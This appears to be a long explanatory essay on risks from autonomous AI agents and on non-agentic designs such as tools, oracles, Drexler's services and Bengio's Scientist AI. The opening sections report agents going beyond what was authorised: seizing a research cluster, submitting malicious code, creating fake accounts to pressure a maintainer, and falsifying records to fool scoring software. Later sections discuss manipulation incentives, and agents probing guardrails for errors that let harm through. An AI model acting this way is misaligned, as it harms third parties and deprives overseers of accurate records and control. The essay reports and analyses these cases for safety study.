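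Much remains unknown. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. There was so much material that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis, and copies of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the agents involved. They noticed no lies in its work but could not rule them out. There is also little evidence about how the agents would have responded to an order to stop. Many runs ended at the same time on 12 July, probably because some outside process killed them. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, some decided to wait for access to return.

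### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, saw similar behaviour on a smaller scale later that month while testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with several models. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters to see everything the models could do. It had not told them to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

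eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

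An agent that attacks people because it thinks they are part of an exercise is less alarming than one that knowingly attacks real people. In August, AISI could not yet tell which it had seen. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons did not support that conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

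The second round of experiments took place in a simulation, so a model that suspected this would have been right. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. They warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor and complicate the analysis of misbehaviour seen in simulations. A model that accepts bad arguments that it is only being tested could also accept them during real use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) offers a compatible diagnosis of motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

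Both cases give the third premise only limited support. The agents acted well beyond what anyone had authorised, and sought access and credentials along the way, but they did so for the narrow task of passing a test. Nothing in the published accounts shows an agent trying to secure power that would outlast its assignment.

Critics can add that both organisations had asked the agents to hack, without some of the usual protections. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tasks with the protections of the ordinary ChatGPT product (its instructions and surrounding software), the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. "Enough affordances" is therefore too crude a condition, because the same model with a similar ability to act can be much safer in one setting than in another.

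Supporters of the premise reasonably reply that developers will not control every setting. Users write their own instructions, and others can copy or build models of similar ability without the same protections. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

### Whether people can correct a system afterwards

In both cases people regained control and then began repairing the systems. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. OpenAI stopped the test runs, locked away the research model and paused some of its training. It is now developing training tasks that reward agents for recognising a broken assignment and stopping safely. These responses support the best objection to the fourth premise, which is that failures appear first in systems people can still fix. Developers learn from each one how to prevent the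 next, so an uncorrectable system may never arrive without warning.

Omohundro and Bostrom reply that an agent has a reason to protect its present goals, because a version of itself with different goals would no longer pursue them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described how a weak system that expects to be corrected if it misbehaves could therefore behave well until it is strong enough for correction to fail. Its early good behaviour would then be poor evidence of how it will behave later, and developers would have fewer failures to learn from than the objection assumes.

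The July agents, by contrast, left a huge written record of their cheating, but people were still slow to notice the problem. An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage on 5 July did not grasp its significance. A security alert on 19 July finally led the company to the agents, which by then had taken full administrative control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning, which was not running on those tests, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

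The agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All were small, obvious attempts to deceive the scoring software, with almost no sign that the agents wanted to deceive people. But developers need accurate records to correct a system, and a more capable system with a reason to mislead them could use the same skill to do so.

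Neither incident can settle the dispute, because the fourth premise concerns more capable systems. People who accept the premise would also expect correction to work on the agents of 2026. The two sides disagree about future systems. The objection will be stronger if misbehaviour becomes easier to find and repair as models improve, and the premise will be stronger if detection falls behind.

### Risk without hidden goals

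Mitchell and colleagues oppose fully autonomous agents with a more modest argument that doesn't rely on any of the four premises. They argue that the risk to people grows as people hand over more control, even if the system's only aim is the one its user gave it. A person can notice a language model's mistake before acting on it if the model only answers questions. But when the model also chooses and carries out the steps, an early mistake affects everything that follows and may do harm before anyone looks. Wider access makes the consequences worse. An agent that can read private files and send messages can leak the files by accident or because an outsider has tricked it.

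Their starkest example is from 1980 and doesn't involve modern AI. American warning computers, which had no goals and no reason to deceive anyone, mistakenly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way to North America. People prevented a disaster by comparing the alarm with other warning systems before acting. If the same computers had controlled the response, nobody would have had the chance to check the alarm first.

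This argument avoids most of the objections to the longer one because it does not depend on whether networks have goals or only habits, whether Gallow is right about self-preservation, or whether any system will ever be beyond correction. One objection to it is that people make mistakes too. A tired operator may approve a bad action or block a good one, and in some emergencies a machine that waits for permission will act too late. Giving up some human control therefore does not always increase risk. The argument is most convincing where an error would be serious and hard to reverse, and where a person has enough time and information to catch it.

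The modest argument also supports a more modest policy, which is for developers to keep people involved in consequential decisions. Ruling out capable agents even when a person approves every step requires something closer to the four premises, in particular the worry that a system with its own aims could mislead that person into giving approval.

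## Tools, oracles and services: the first designs without goals

Three early designs were meant to keep a system's intelligence while removing part of what makes it an agent. Holden Karnofsky's tool has neither goals nor the power to act on them. An oracle can only answer questions. Eric Drexler's services take the place of a single general system that has open-ended goals.

### Karnofsky's tool

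In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, from May 2012, Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a safe AI. As he describes it, the program scores possible routes on factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. The program plans routes far better than Karnofsky could, but it has no goal that depends on the driver's choice, so it has no reason to trick anyone.

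Karnofsky generalised this into two steps. A tool first calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. It then explains the result to the user, including the action's likely intermediate effects and other actions that score well. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the action. In most existing software, programmers can separate the two steps, so they can choose whether the program explains the action or carries it out. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each.

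The tool can work out plans, but it has no step that carries them out and no overarching "want". Karnofsky thought such a tool would be extraordinarily useful. A very intelligent one might even help people build safer agents, since they could use it to test a goal before giving that goal to an agent.

A tool can still misinterpret a request. *Tools versus agents* describes asking an AI to prevent human suffering and getting two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out. A tool would only list the plans, and a person reading the list would reject the first, so much of the tool's safety depends on that person.

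*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces Karnofsky's answers to several objections he had heard in conversation. Some people thought a powerful AI would have to rewrite its own code, which would make it an agent. He replied that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool. Others said a tool would need to collect data, which is a kind of action. He answered that it could explain what data it needed and let people collect it, and that they might later skip some of their reviews once experience showed this was safe. But each skipped review turns a suggestion into an action, so a tool could gradually become an agent without anyone deciding to build one.

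### An oracle that only answers questions

In the same year, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI" in *Thinking inside the box*. An oracle does nothing in the world except answer questions, for example by explaining a scientific result or advising on a strategy. This design limits the actions available to a system but allows it to have goals. They criticised various methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

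An oracle is dangerous because it may have a goal that its answers can serve. Karnofsky distinguished his tool from this picture of a hostile AI "trapped in a box", because a tool has no motives to hold in check. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several ways an oracle could go wrong. It might manipulate users into asking easy but useless questions, or simplify the world so that questions about it are easier to answer. Its understanding of "staying inside the box" might also shift as it learned more. Even an oracle that did none of this could help a user who wanted to do harm.

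A participant in a 2012 online discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, thought that an oracle's goal would cover only the question it was answering. Such an oracle would have no reason to influence later questions, but it could still have a reason to make its current answer come true.

### Drexler's many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether anyone would need a single general agent. His alternative, "comprehensive AI services", is a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a component. Some services develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could.

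Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system would benefit from superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task is only to turn one text into another. If developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, any computation it spends on something else counts against it. Drexler concludes that a system can have broad knowledge without having broad aims, and that strong optimisation can narrow what it does. He answers the argument from instrumental convergence in the same way, because staying in operation and gathering resources are useful for goals that extend indefinitely into the future but do little for a task that ends when the document is translated.

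Drexler applied the same reasoning to much larger projects. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had warned that a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that cancer research consists of many tasks, including modelling biological systems, running experiments, allocating money, judging rival proposals and treating patients. Different systems could do these jobs and check one another's work, while people supervised the steps where law and ethics already require it.

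Drexler allows a service to be an agent if it is stable and has a bounded task. He also expects machines to take over decisions that must be made quickly, such as launching defensive missiles. But he thinks people can keep control of strategy, where they have more time and the stakes are higher, because a system that can make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options.

Drexler acknowledges that there is no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents. Advanced services would make such agents easier to build, and several services working together might behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Language models have made the line harder to draw, because the same model can translate, give advice, write code or run as an agent. Developers can still give such a model one bounded task at a time, but the limit then comes from how they use it and no longer from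 what it can do.

### Plans that people cannot check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, argued that removing an AI's power to act solves less than it seems to. He had earlier written that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it must decide what to learn and pick one answer from a vast number. Karnofsky objected that this was vague and ignored ordinary software that works as a tool. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) is more specific.

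Karnofsky had sketched a program that predicts the outcome of every possible action and reports the best one. Yudkowsky pointed out that not even Google Maps checks every possible route. A planner has to search selectively, and for hard problems it will usually find a good answer rather than the best one. He used Rubik's Cube to show how hard such a search can be. It is easy to compute where any sequence of turns leads, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. A machine that planned better than people in every field would have to invent such search methods itself. Its plans would then depend on which plans its methods produced most easily, as well as on the user's goal.

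A tool that can find good plans needs most of the abilities of an agent. Both must understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, and search among them for a good outcome. The tool must also explain its plan. These abilities do not show that a tool wants anything, since a program can search for short routes without caring whether anyone drives them. But a tool's search can find a dangerous plan as easily as an agent's can, and then only the person reading the plan can prevent it from being carried out.

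The person reading the plan may not be able to judge it. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why a pawn must move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. In another example from Yudkowsky's reply, a machine recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People cannot confirm that the protein will fold as predicted, so they have to trust the machine's answer.

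The protein is the weaker example, because a laboratory could make and test it before any patient received it. The objection is stronger for plans that people can try only once, such as a reform of a whole economy. Someone who approves such a plan without understanding it has the final say only in a formal sense.

The obvious remedy, requiring plans that people can understand, makes the program choose its explanations partly by their effect on a person. Yudkowsky argued that this creates a new problem however developers score the explanations. If they score the final outcome, the program may do best with a false explanation that leads people to do what it rates as good. If they instead score the accuracy of what the user comes to believe, it may do best by making the belief come true.

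He took his example of the second problem from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that the patient will inevitably die soon. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which makes the answer correct and eliminates the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky objected that nobody had yet turned the English phrase "Just make suggestions" into a precise specification that was safe. He allowed that a tool might turn out to be the best design, and he did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

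Drexler later proposed avoiding the first problem by scoring advice on what would happen if a client followed it. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to a client who follows it and nothing to one who does not. An honest account of the plan has a 50 per cent chance of persuading the client, and an exaggerated one has a 90 per cent chance. If developers score the adviser on actual results, the honest account scores 5 on average and the exaggerated one scores 9. Under Drexler's method both score 10, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating.

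This removes a reason to manipulate the client but does not ensure a good plan. The adviser still has to predict the plan's costs and risks correctly, and the client still has to recognise a bad option. Drexler also warned that competition may favour advisers who give appealing advice over those who give sound advice.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy looks safer than rewarding it for results when its forecasts cannot affect the outcome, because it then seems to have no stake in what happens. If a forecast can affect the outcome, the forecaster does have a stake. A forecast of a bank run, for example, can help cause one, because depositors who expect others to withdraw their money have a reason to withdraw their own first.

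Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run in the next month. If it announces 0.10, most depositors stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.10. If it announces 0.99, they panic and the probability becomes 0.99. Either forecast is accurate once the system has published it.

A common score for such forecasts is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A lower loss is better, and complete confidence in the right outcome gives a loss of zero.

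| Announced probability of a run | Actual probability | Loss if there is a run | Loss if there is no run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.056 |

The expected loss is the average of the two possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. For the low forecast, that is 0.10 × 2.303 + 0.90 × 0.105, or about 0.325. For the high forecast, it is 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.056. The forecaster cuts its expected loss by more than four-fifths by causing the run.

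The scoring rule works well when nobody sees the forecast. The probability of a run would then stay at 0.10 whatever the system predicted, and a forecast of 0.99 would have an expected loss of about 4.15. The forecaster does best when events are predictable, whether or not they are disasters. A reassuring forecast of 0.001 that reduced the actual risk to 0.001 would have an expected loss of only about 0.008. In this example, however, a panic is more predictable than an ordinary month.

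A system that only gives answers can therefore still steer events, but whether it learns to do so depends on its training. Suppose developers keep training the forecaster after deployment on how its published forecasts turn out. In cases like this one, alarming forecasts will earn a lower loss, so training will tend to strengthen the settings that produce them, even if no developer wants a bank run. The forecaster then becomes an agent in a limited sense, because training has shaped its answers by their effects on the world.

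Developers could instead train the forecaster only on historical records that its own forecasts never influenced, so that training would not reward it for causing a run. Bengio and colleagues later made removing this incentive central to their Scientist AI. Participants in the 2012 discussion disagreed about how easily the problem would arise. One thought that programmers would have to build it in deliberately, because the natural design for a tool would compute the correct answer without accounting for the effects of giving it. Another replied that a general predictor might account for those effects by default, since its own behaviour is an ordinary part of the world and it has plenty of data about that behaviour.

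Even a forecaster with no incentive to cause the run has to publish some number, and in this example both 0.10 and 0.99 would prove accurate. One way around this, mentioned in the same discussion, is to ask what would happen if a random event caused the system to discard its forecast unread. The forecast cannot influence what happens in that case, but it gives the bank's directors only the risk of a run when no forecast appears, and that risk may change as soon as they publish it.

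## Scientist AI: a predictor with no stake in outcomes

The bank forecaster would have no reason to cause a run if nothing that happened after a forecast could affect its training. Bengio and his collaborators designed Scientist AI around that condition. The system they described in 2025 has a world model, which produces theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. They wanted it to speed up science, check the actions of agents, and help researchers build still more capable AI without relying on agents to do it.

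That proposal contained no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) supplies the mathematics for its central component, the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. "Disinterested" means that the Predictor has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from Bengio's organisation LawZero, compares this lack of a stake to gravity, which pulls an apple down in the same way whoever is asleep under the tree. The Predictor can still model agents in detail and can forecast, for instance, that a fraudster will lie, without having any reason to lie itself.

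The 2026 paper also calls the Predictor honest, in the narrow sense that its answers depend on the evidence, its starting assumptions and the available computing power, and never on what the answers will lead to. An honest Predictor can therefore still be wrong, for example if the evidence is misleading or there is too little computing power.

### Separating claims from facts

A language model learns what people are likely to write next, including their lies, their flattery and their wish to stay alive. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio about Scientist AI, describes its aim as working out what is probably true instead of what a human would say next.

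Before training, software rewrites every source in the training data, a step called epistemic contextualisation. It records most text as a communication act, meaning that a named source said something at a certain time and place. It states as plain fact only direct measurements, the results of running a program, and proven results. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared is false, but the rewritten record is true because it states only that the claim appeared on the society's website in 2025. A greeting such as "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it is true that a particular person said it.

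If the process stopped there, the Predictor would only learn what people tend to say. So for each claim in the data, training also adds an unobserved statement that the claim is true, and the Predictor has to give that statement a probability. The probability is useful if it helps explain the rest of the evidence. For example, a single fact about a chemical compound can account for laboratory readings, textbook passages and arguments in several languages that would otherwise need separate explanations. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect the best explanations of the data to rely on facts about the world as well as facts about who said what. A user could then ask what doctors say about a treatment or whether the treatment works, and get different answers.

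### From evidence to a probability

Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating starting assumptions on all the evidence. These assumptions, called the prior, favour explanations with shorter descriptions.

Suppose the prior probability that a new drug lowers blood pressure is 0.50, and its manufacturer then announces that it does. If manufacturers make such announcements for 90 per cent of drugs that work and 60 per cent of those that don't, the announcement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the probability rises only to 0.60. A laboratory then gets a result that is eight times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. This raises the odds to 12 to 1, a probability of about 0.92. A system that imitated the manufacturer would have said from the start that the drug works.

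No computer can do this calculation for every possible explanation of everything people have written. A second trained model, the Explainer, therefore proposes a few hypotheses relevant to the question. The Predictor estimates the probability of each and averages its answer over them, weighted by those probabilities. If the question is whether the next patient's blood pressure will fall, the Explainer might propose the hypothesis that the drug works. Suppose the Predictor gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.92, and a fall has a probability of 0.7 if the drug works and 0.3 if it doesn't. The answer is then 0.92 × 0.7 + 0.08 × 0.3, or about 0.67. The system can show people the hypotheses along with the answer. For a mathematical conjecture, the hypotheses might form the outline of a proof.

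### Training that ignores consequences

In consequence-invariant training, the effects of a system's deployed outputs never influence how the system is adjusted. Developers may score the Predictor on how closely it approaches the posterior for a fixed body of data, but they may not score it, update it or choose between saved versions based on the actual, predicted or hoped-for effects of its answers.

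This rule excludes reinforcement learning from human ratings, because the reward depends on how an answer affects the person rating it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes AI flattery to this dependence. The rule also excludes rewards for completing tasks in the world, winning customers, making money or even preventing harm, because any of these would give the Predictor a preference about the future and so a reason to bias its answers.

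The rule would bar developers from releasing several versions and keeping the one that forecasts best in use, because a version might do well by making its own forecasts come true. Read strictly, it would also stop a company from keeping the version its customers liked most.

The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers may add the observed results to a larger dataset for a later training run, where they are treated like any other evidence. A trained component may also choose which databases to search, as long as it is rewarded for matching the posterior more closely and not for any effect the search has on the world.

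The formal definition relies on symmetry. Training is consequence-invariant if it would go exactly the same way after swapping possible futures that the prior treats as equally likely, while leaving the past unchanged. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the published forecast affects the odds of the next move. Swapping up and down produces a mirror-image world that is just as likely. A Predictor that respects this symmetry cannot steer the number towards +5 from both above and below, because it would also have to steer it towards −5. But it could steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The definition therefore excludes many preferences about the future, but not all. Outsiders would also find it hard to check that a training process satisfies it.

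### The guardrail in numbers

A scaffold connects the Predictor to the outside world. Unlike the training process, the scaffold may take consequences into account, but only under explicit rules that people can audit. One such rule could be to publish the less harmful of two forecasts that would each come true if published. The most important rule is the guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would add too much risk.

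The designers first describe a harmful event in ordinary language. For each proposed answer, the guardrail then gets from the Predictor the probability of that event if the scaffold releases the answer and the probability if it doesn't. It converts both to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it doesn't. Subtracting the second log-odds from the first gives the excess log-odds of releasing the answer.

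If the probability of harm is 0.02 when the guardrail releases an answer and 0.001 when it doesn't, the excess is ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.001/0.999). That is −3.89 + 6.91, or about 3.0. This exceeds a threshold of 2, so the guardrail withholds the answer.

| Probability of harm if withheld | Probability of harm if released | Increase in probability | Excess log-odds | Decision at a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
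| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 3.0 | Withhold |
| 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.000019 | 3.0 | Withhold |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.4 | Release |

As the other rows show, log-odds measure how much an answer multiplies the odds of harm, not how much probability it adds. At this threshold, the guardrail blocks an answer that adds about two chances in 100,000 of harm and releases one that adds one chance in ten. This makes sense if the main concern is a catastrophe that would otherwise be very unlikely, but much less sense if the situation is already dangerous. Designers could choose a lower threshold for dangerous situations, but the guardrail would then withhold more harmless answers.

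Small increases can also accumulate. Three answers that each add 1.0 to the log-odds of harm would each pass the guardrail, but together they would raise the probability of harm from 0.001 to about 0.02, the same increase that the guardrail blocked in a single answer. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the risk from the whole deployment. They suggest dividing that limit among the individual answers but leave the method to later work.

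The guardrail is also based on the assumption that withholding an answer is safe. When a doctor needs advice during an emergency, withholding it may be more dangerous than giving it, and the paper says such cases need a separate analysis.

### The safety bound

Consequence-invariant training does not guarantee a safe Predictor, because a half-trained network makes many errors and some pattern of errors might be dangerous. The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, defined as one that, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm over the whole deployment by more than the designers allow.

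Suppose a vast collection of untrained networks with random settings is sorted into groups by how far their answers are from the posterior. According to the theorem, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor at any step of training is at most the largest dangerous share in any group, multiplied by the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within any group. If the largest share were one in a billion and training could multiply a group's share by no more than 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million.

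The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that the second quantity has a limit. The main question is whether both quantities are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that only a small share of Predictors would be dangerous, because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Their example is a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm many healthy users, the chatbot would have to make them gradually more vulnerable, and the Predictor would have to misjudge each critical reply as safe. With 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, that means 10,000 misjudgements. If 1 per cent of comparable Predictors made any given misjudgement, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

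That figure is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. But in real networks, a single flaw can cause the same error thousands of times. Suppose that one Predictor in 10,000 has learned to treat any gently worded reply as harmless. That flaw could produce all 10,000 misjudgements, so the share of dangerous Predictors would be at least 1 in 10,000. The paper's appendix acknowledges a version of this problem, in which dangerous errors lie in directions that the training score barely penalises.

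The second quantity should be small because training does not reward dangerous errors for their consequences. A dangerous Predictor could become more common only by accident, for example if the features that help a network learn quickly also tend to make it underestimate harm. The lack of such a reward is a good reason to expect less danger than from training that rewards results, but it does not establish how likely such an accident is. Bengio and colleagues propose checking whether signals available during training can predict which networks have a harmless stand-in for the dangerous pattern.

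Researchers can also search for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but the claim would remain unproven if the search found none. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers cannot estimate what share of good Predictors are dangerous by generating networks at random and counting.

A simpler result does not need the theorem's assumption. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, a Predictor that has converged will be too. However, any Predictor built in practice will be imperfect, and this result does not cover imperfect Predictors.

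### Weak points in the design

The rewriting step has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. It has to decide what counts as a direct measurement, which is difficult because even a thermometer reading usually reaches a dataset in a file that somebody wrote. If it wrongly records a claim as a fact, the Predictor will treat the claim as certain. Bengio and colleagues propose recording doubtful cases as communication acts, checking the data for suspicious entries and withholding more answers where errors would be serious.

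The Predictor must learn only from rewritten data, so developers would have to train a new model rather than start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people. But the paper suggests retraining an ordinary model with the new method as an experiment, to see whether it becomes safer or reasons more accurately.

It is also uncertain whether the Predictor will interpret "x is true" as people do. Outside science and mathematics, nearly all the training data will consist of communication acts, so the Predictor will seldom see confirmed facts of the kind it is supposed to judge. The paper describes its optimism on this point as an assumption and proposes tests, such as checking whether answers stay the same when a question is translated or reworded. It offers no guarantee that the Predictor will converge on the truth about moral claims.

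Another worry is that the network might predict well by developing something like a planner with its own goals, which could give good answers almost everywhere and false ones only where they mattered. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a planner would either appear in the hypotheses the system displays or cause a pattern of errors that training penalises. But they admit that a network might contain information that it cannot express in words, so the displayed hypotheses may be incomplete. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. That claim depends on the argument about rare, coordinated errors, so it cannot also be evidence for that argument.

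The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so even if the Predictor matches the posterior perfectly, both the guardrail and the theorem will miss any hazard that the data show no sign of. The safety case also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, attempts to fool the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. The exclusion of honest mistakes matters most where one error is enough to cause serious harm. For example, wrongly judging a set of laboratory instructions to be harmless could contribute to a disaster without any coordination.

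LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges most of these exclusions but concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That conclusion is plausible for hidden goals in the Predictor, the one danger the paper addresses. It does not extend to misuse, because a more accurate Predictor is also more useful to someone planning an attack.

The 2026 paper improves on one part of the earlier proposal. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for predictions about an imaginary world in which the system did not exist or had no influence. Like the discarded bank forecast, such predictions leave out the effects of publishing them. The later design lets the Predictor forecast the effects of releasing an answer, and relies on the training rule to keep those effects from becoming a reward.

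### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero began within Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded. It started with 15 staff and 30 million US dollars, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025). In August 2025, a Gates Foundation grant helped bring the total to more than 35 million dollars (Hemmadi, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, 2025). In July 2026, LawZero announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026).

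The Canadian and German funding is much larger. LawZero (2026) describes it as "up to" 300 million Canadian dollars, so the organisation may receive less. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that LawZero will open a Berlin office and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

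LawZero's published work is mostly theory. Besides the two main papers and the overview, its *Research* page lists an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers blanked out part of a model's internal activity while it processed a sentence, or added random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. Some developers blank out activity this way during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained and behave differently then. That is a reason to want a safety argument that does not depend on catching misbehaviour during training, but none of these publications reports results from a trained Scientist AI.

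### A predictor inside an agent

*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* objects that the proposal neglects the consequences of success, and predicts that the system will have the same alignment failures as agents. This could happen most easily if someone used a scaffold to query the Predictor in a loop, making it part of an agent. The 2025 paper conceded this possibility. LawZero itself is working on agentic extensions, which its safety case does not cover.

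Bengio and colleagues see an advantage in building agents this way because the goal would be written in code that people can read, whereas ordinary training leaves it hidden in a network. This directly addresses the premise that training produces goals nobody specified. It does much less about instrumental convergence, because a goal people wrote down can also make resources and continued operation useful. The agent's safety would then depend heavily on the guardrail.

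The guardrail would also face a harder test than the theorem considers. The Predictor's training does not reward errors that let harm through, but an agent pursuing a goal can benefit from finding them. If each harmful action the agent proposes has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing as safe, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A scaffold could suspend the agent after a few refusals, though this would also interrupt agents doing legitimate but risky work.

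The same pressure applies to the description of harm. Bengio and colleagues write that a description able to withstand this pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They consider an imperfect description good enough for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis, and the Predictor never optimises against it. But an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will accept does optimise against the description, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

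## Whether developers can do without agents

A finished Scientist AI would have to compete with agents that can book a trip or repair a program themselves, so it might fail to find buyers even if it were safer. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents are worth more to their users and that the freedom to choose actions makes a system learn and reason better. If both claims are true, a company that withholds agency will sell a less useful and less intelligent product.

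### What agents are worth to users

People rarely want information for its own sake. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route would prefer to arrive without driving, and an investor wants profits more than good advice. With a tool, a person still has to take the last step, and as the tool gets faster, that step takes up a larger share of the total time.

Branwen uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to show how much human review can slow a job down. Suppose a job takes nine hours of machine work and one hour of human review. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, the whole job still takes 1.09 hours, so it is only about nine times faster. The review now takes up 92 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent, and dropping it would make the job another twelve times faster.

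The reviewer may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of chess programs. According to Branwen, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided the games.

This argument now applies well to work done entirely on computers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, cites AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Another run found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes. People could hardly have kept up if they had needed to approve every command. The report also estimates that the computing cost of a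 fixed AI job will fall at least fourfold a year if present trends continue. At a fourfold fall each year, a job costing a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. Reviewers' wages will not fall as fast, so human review will make up a growing share of the total cost.

But by the same arithmetic, agents add little to some kinds of work. One of Branwen's own examples is a tool that picks out promising drugs, which doctors then test on patients. If the trials take six years and a committee needs a month to choose the candidates, an agent that chose instantly would save just over 1 per cent of the time. Where experiments or patient trials take up most of the time, a system that only answers questions could provide most of the benefit.

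In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that superhuman speed is irrelevant to most real-world tasks. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

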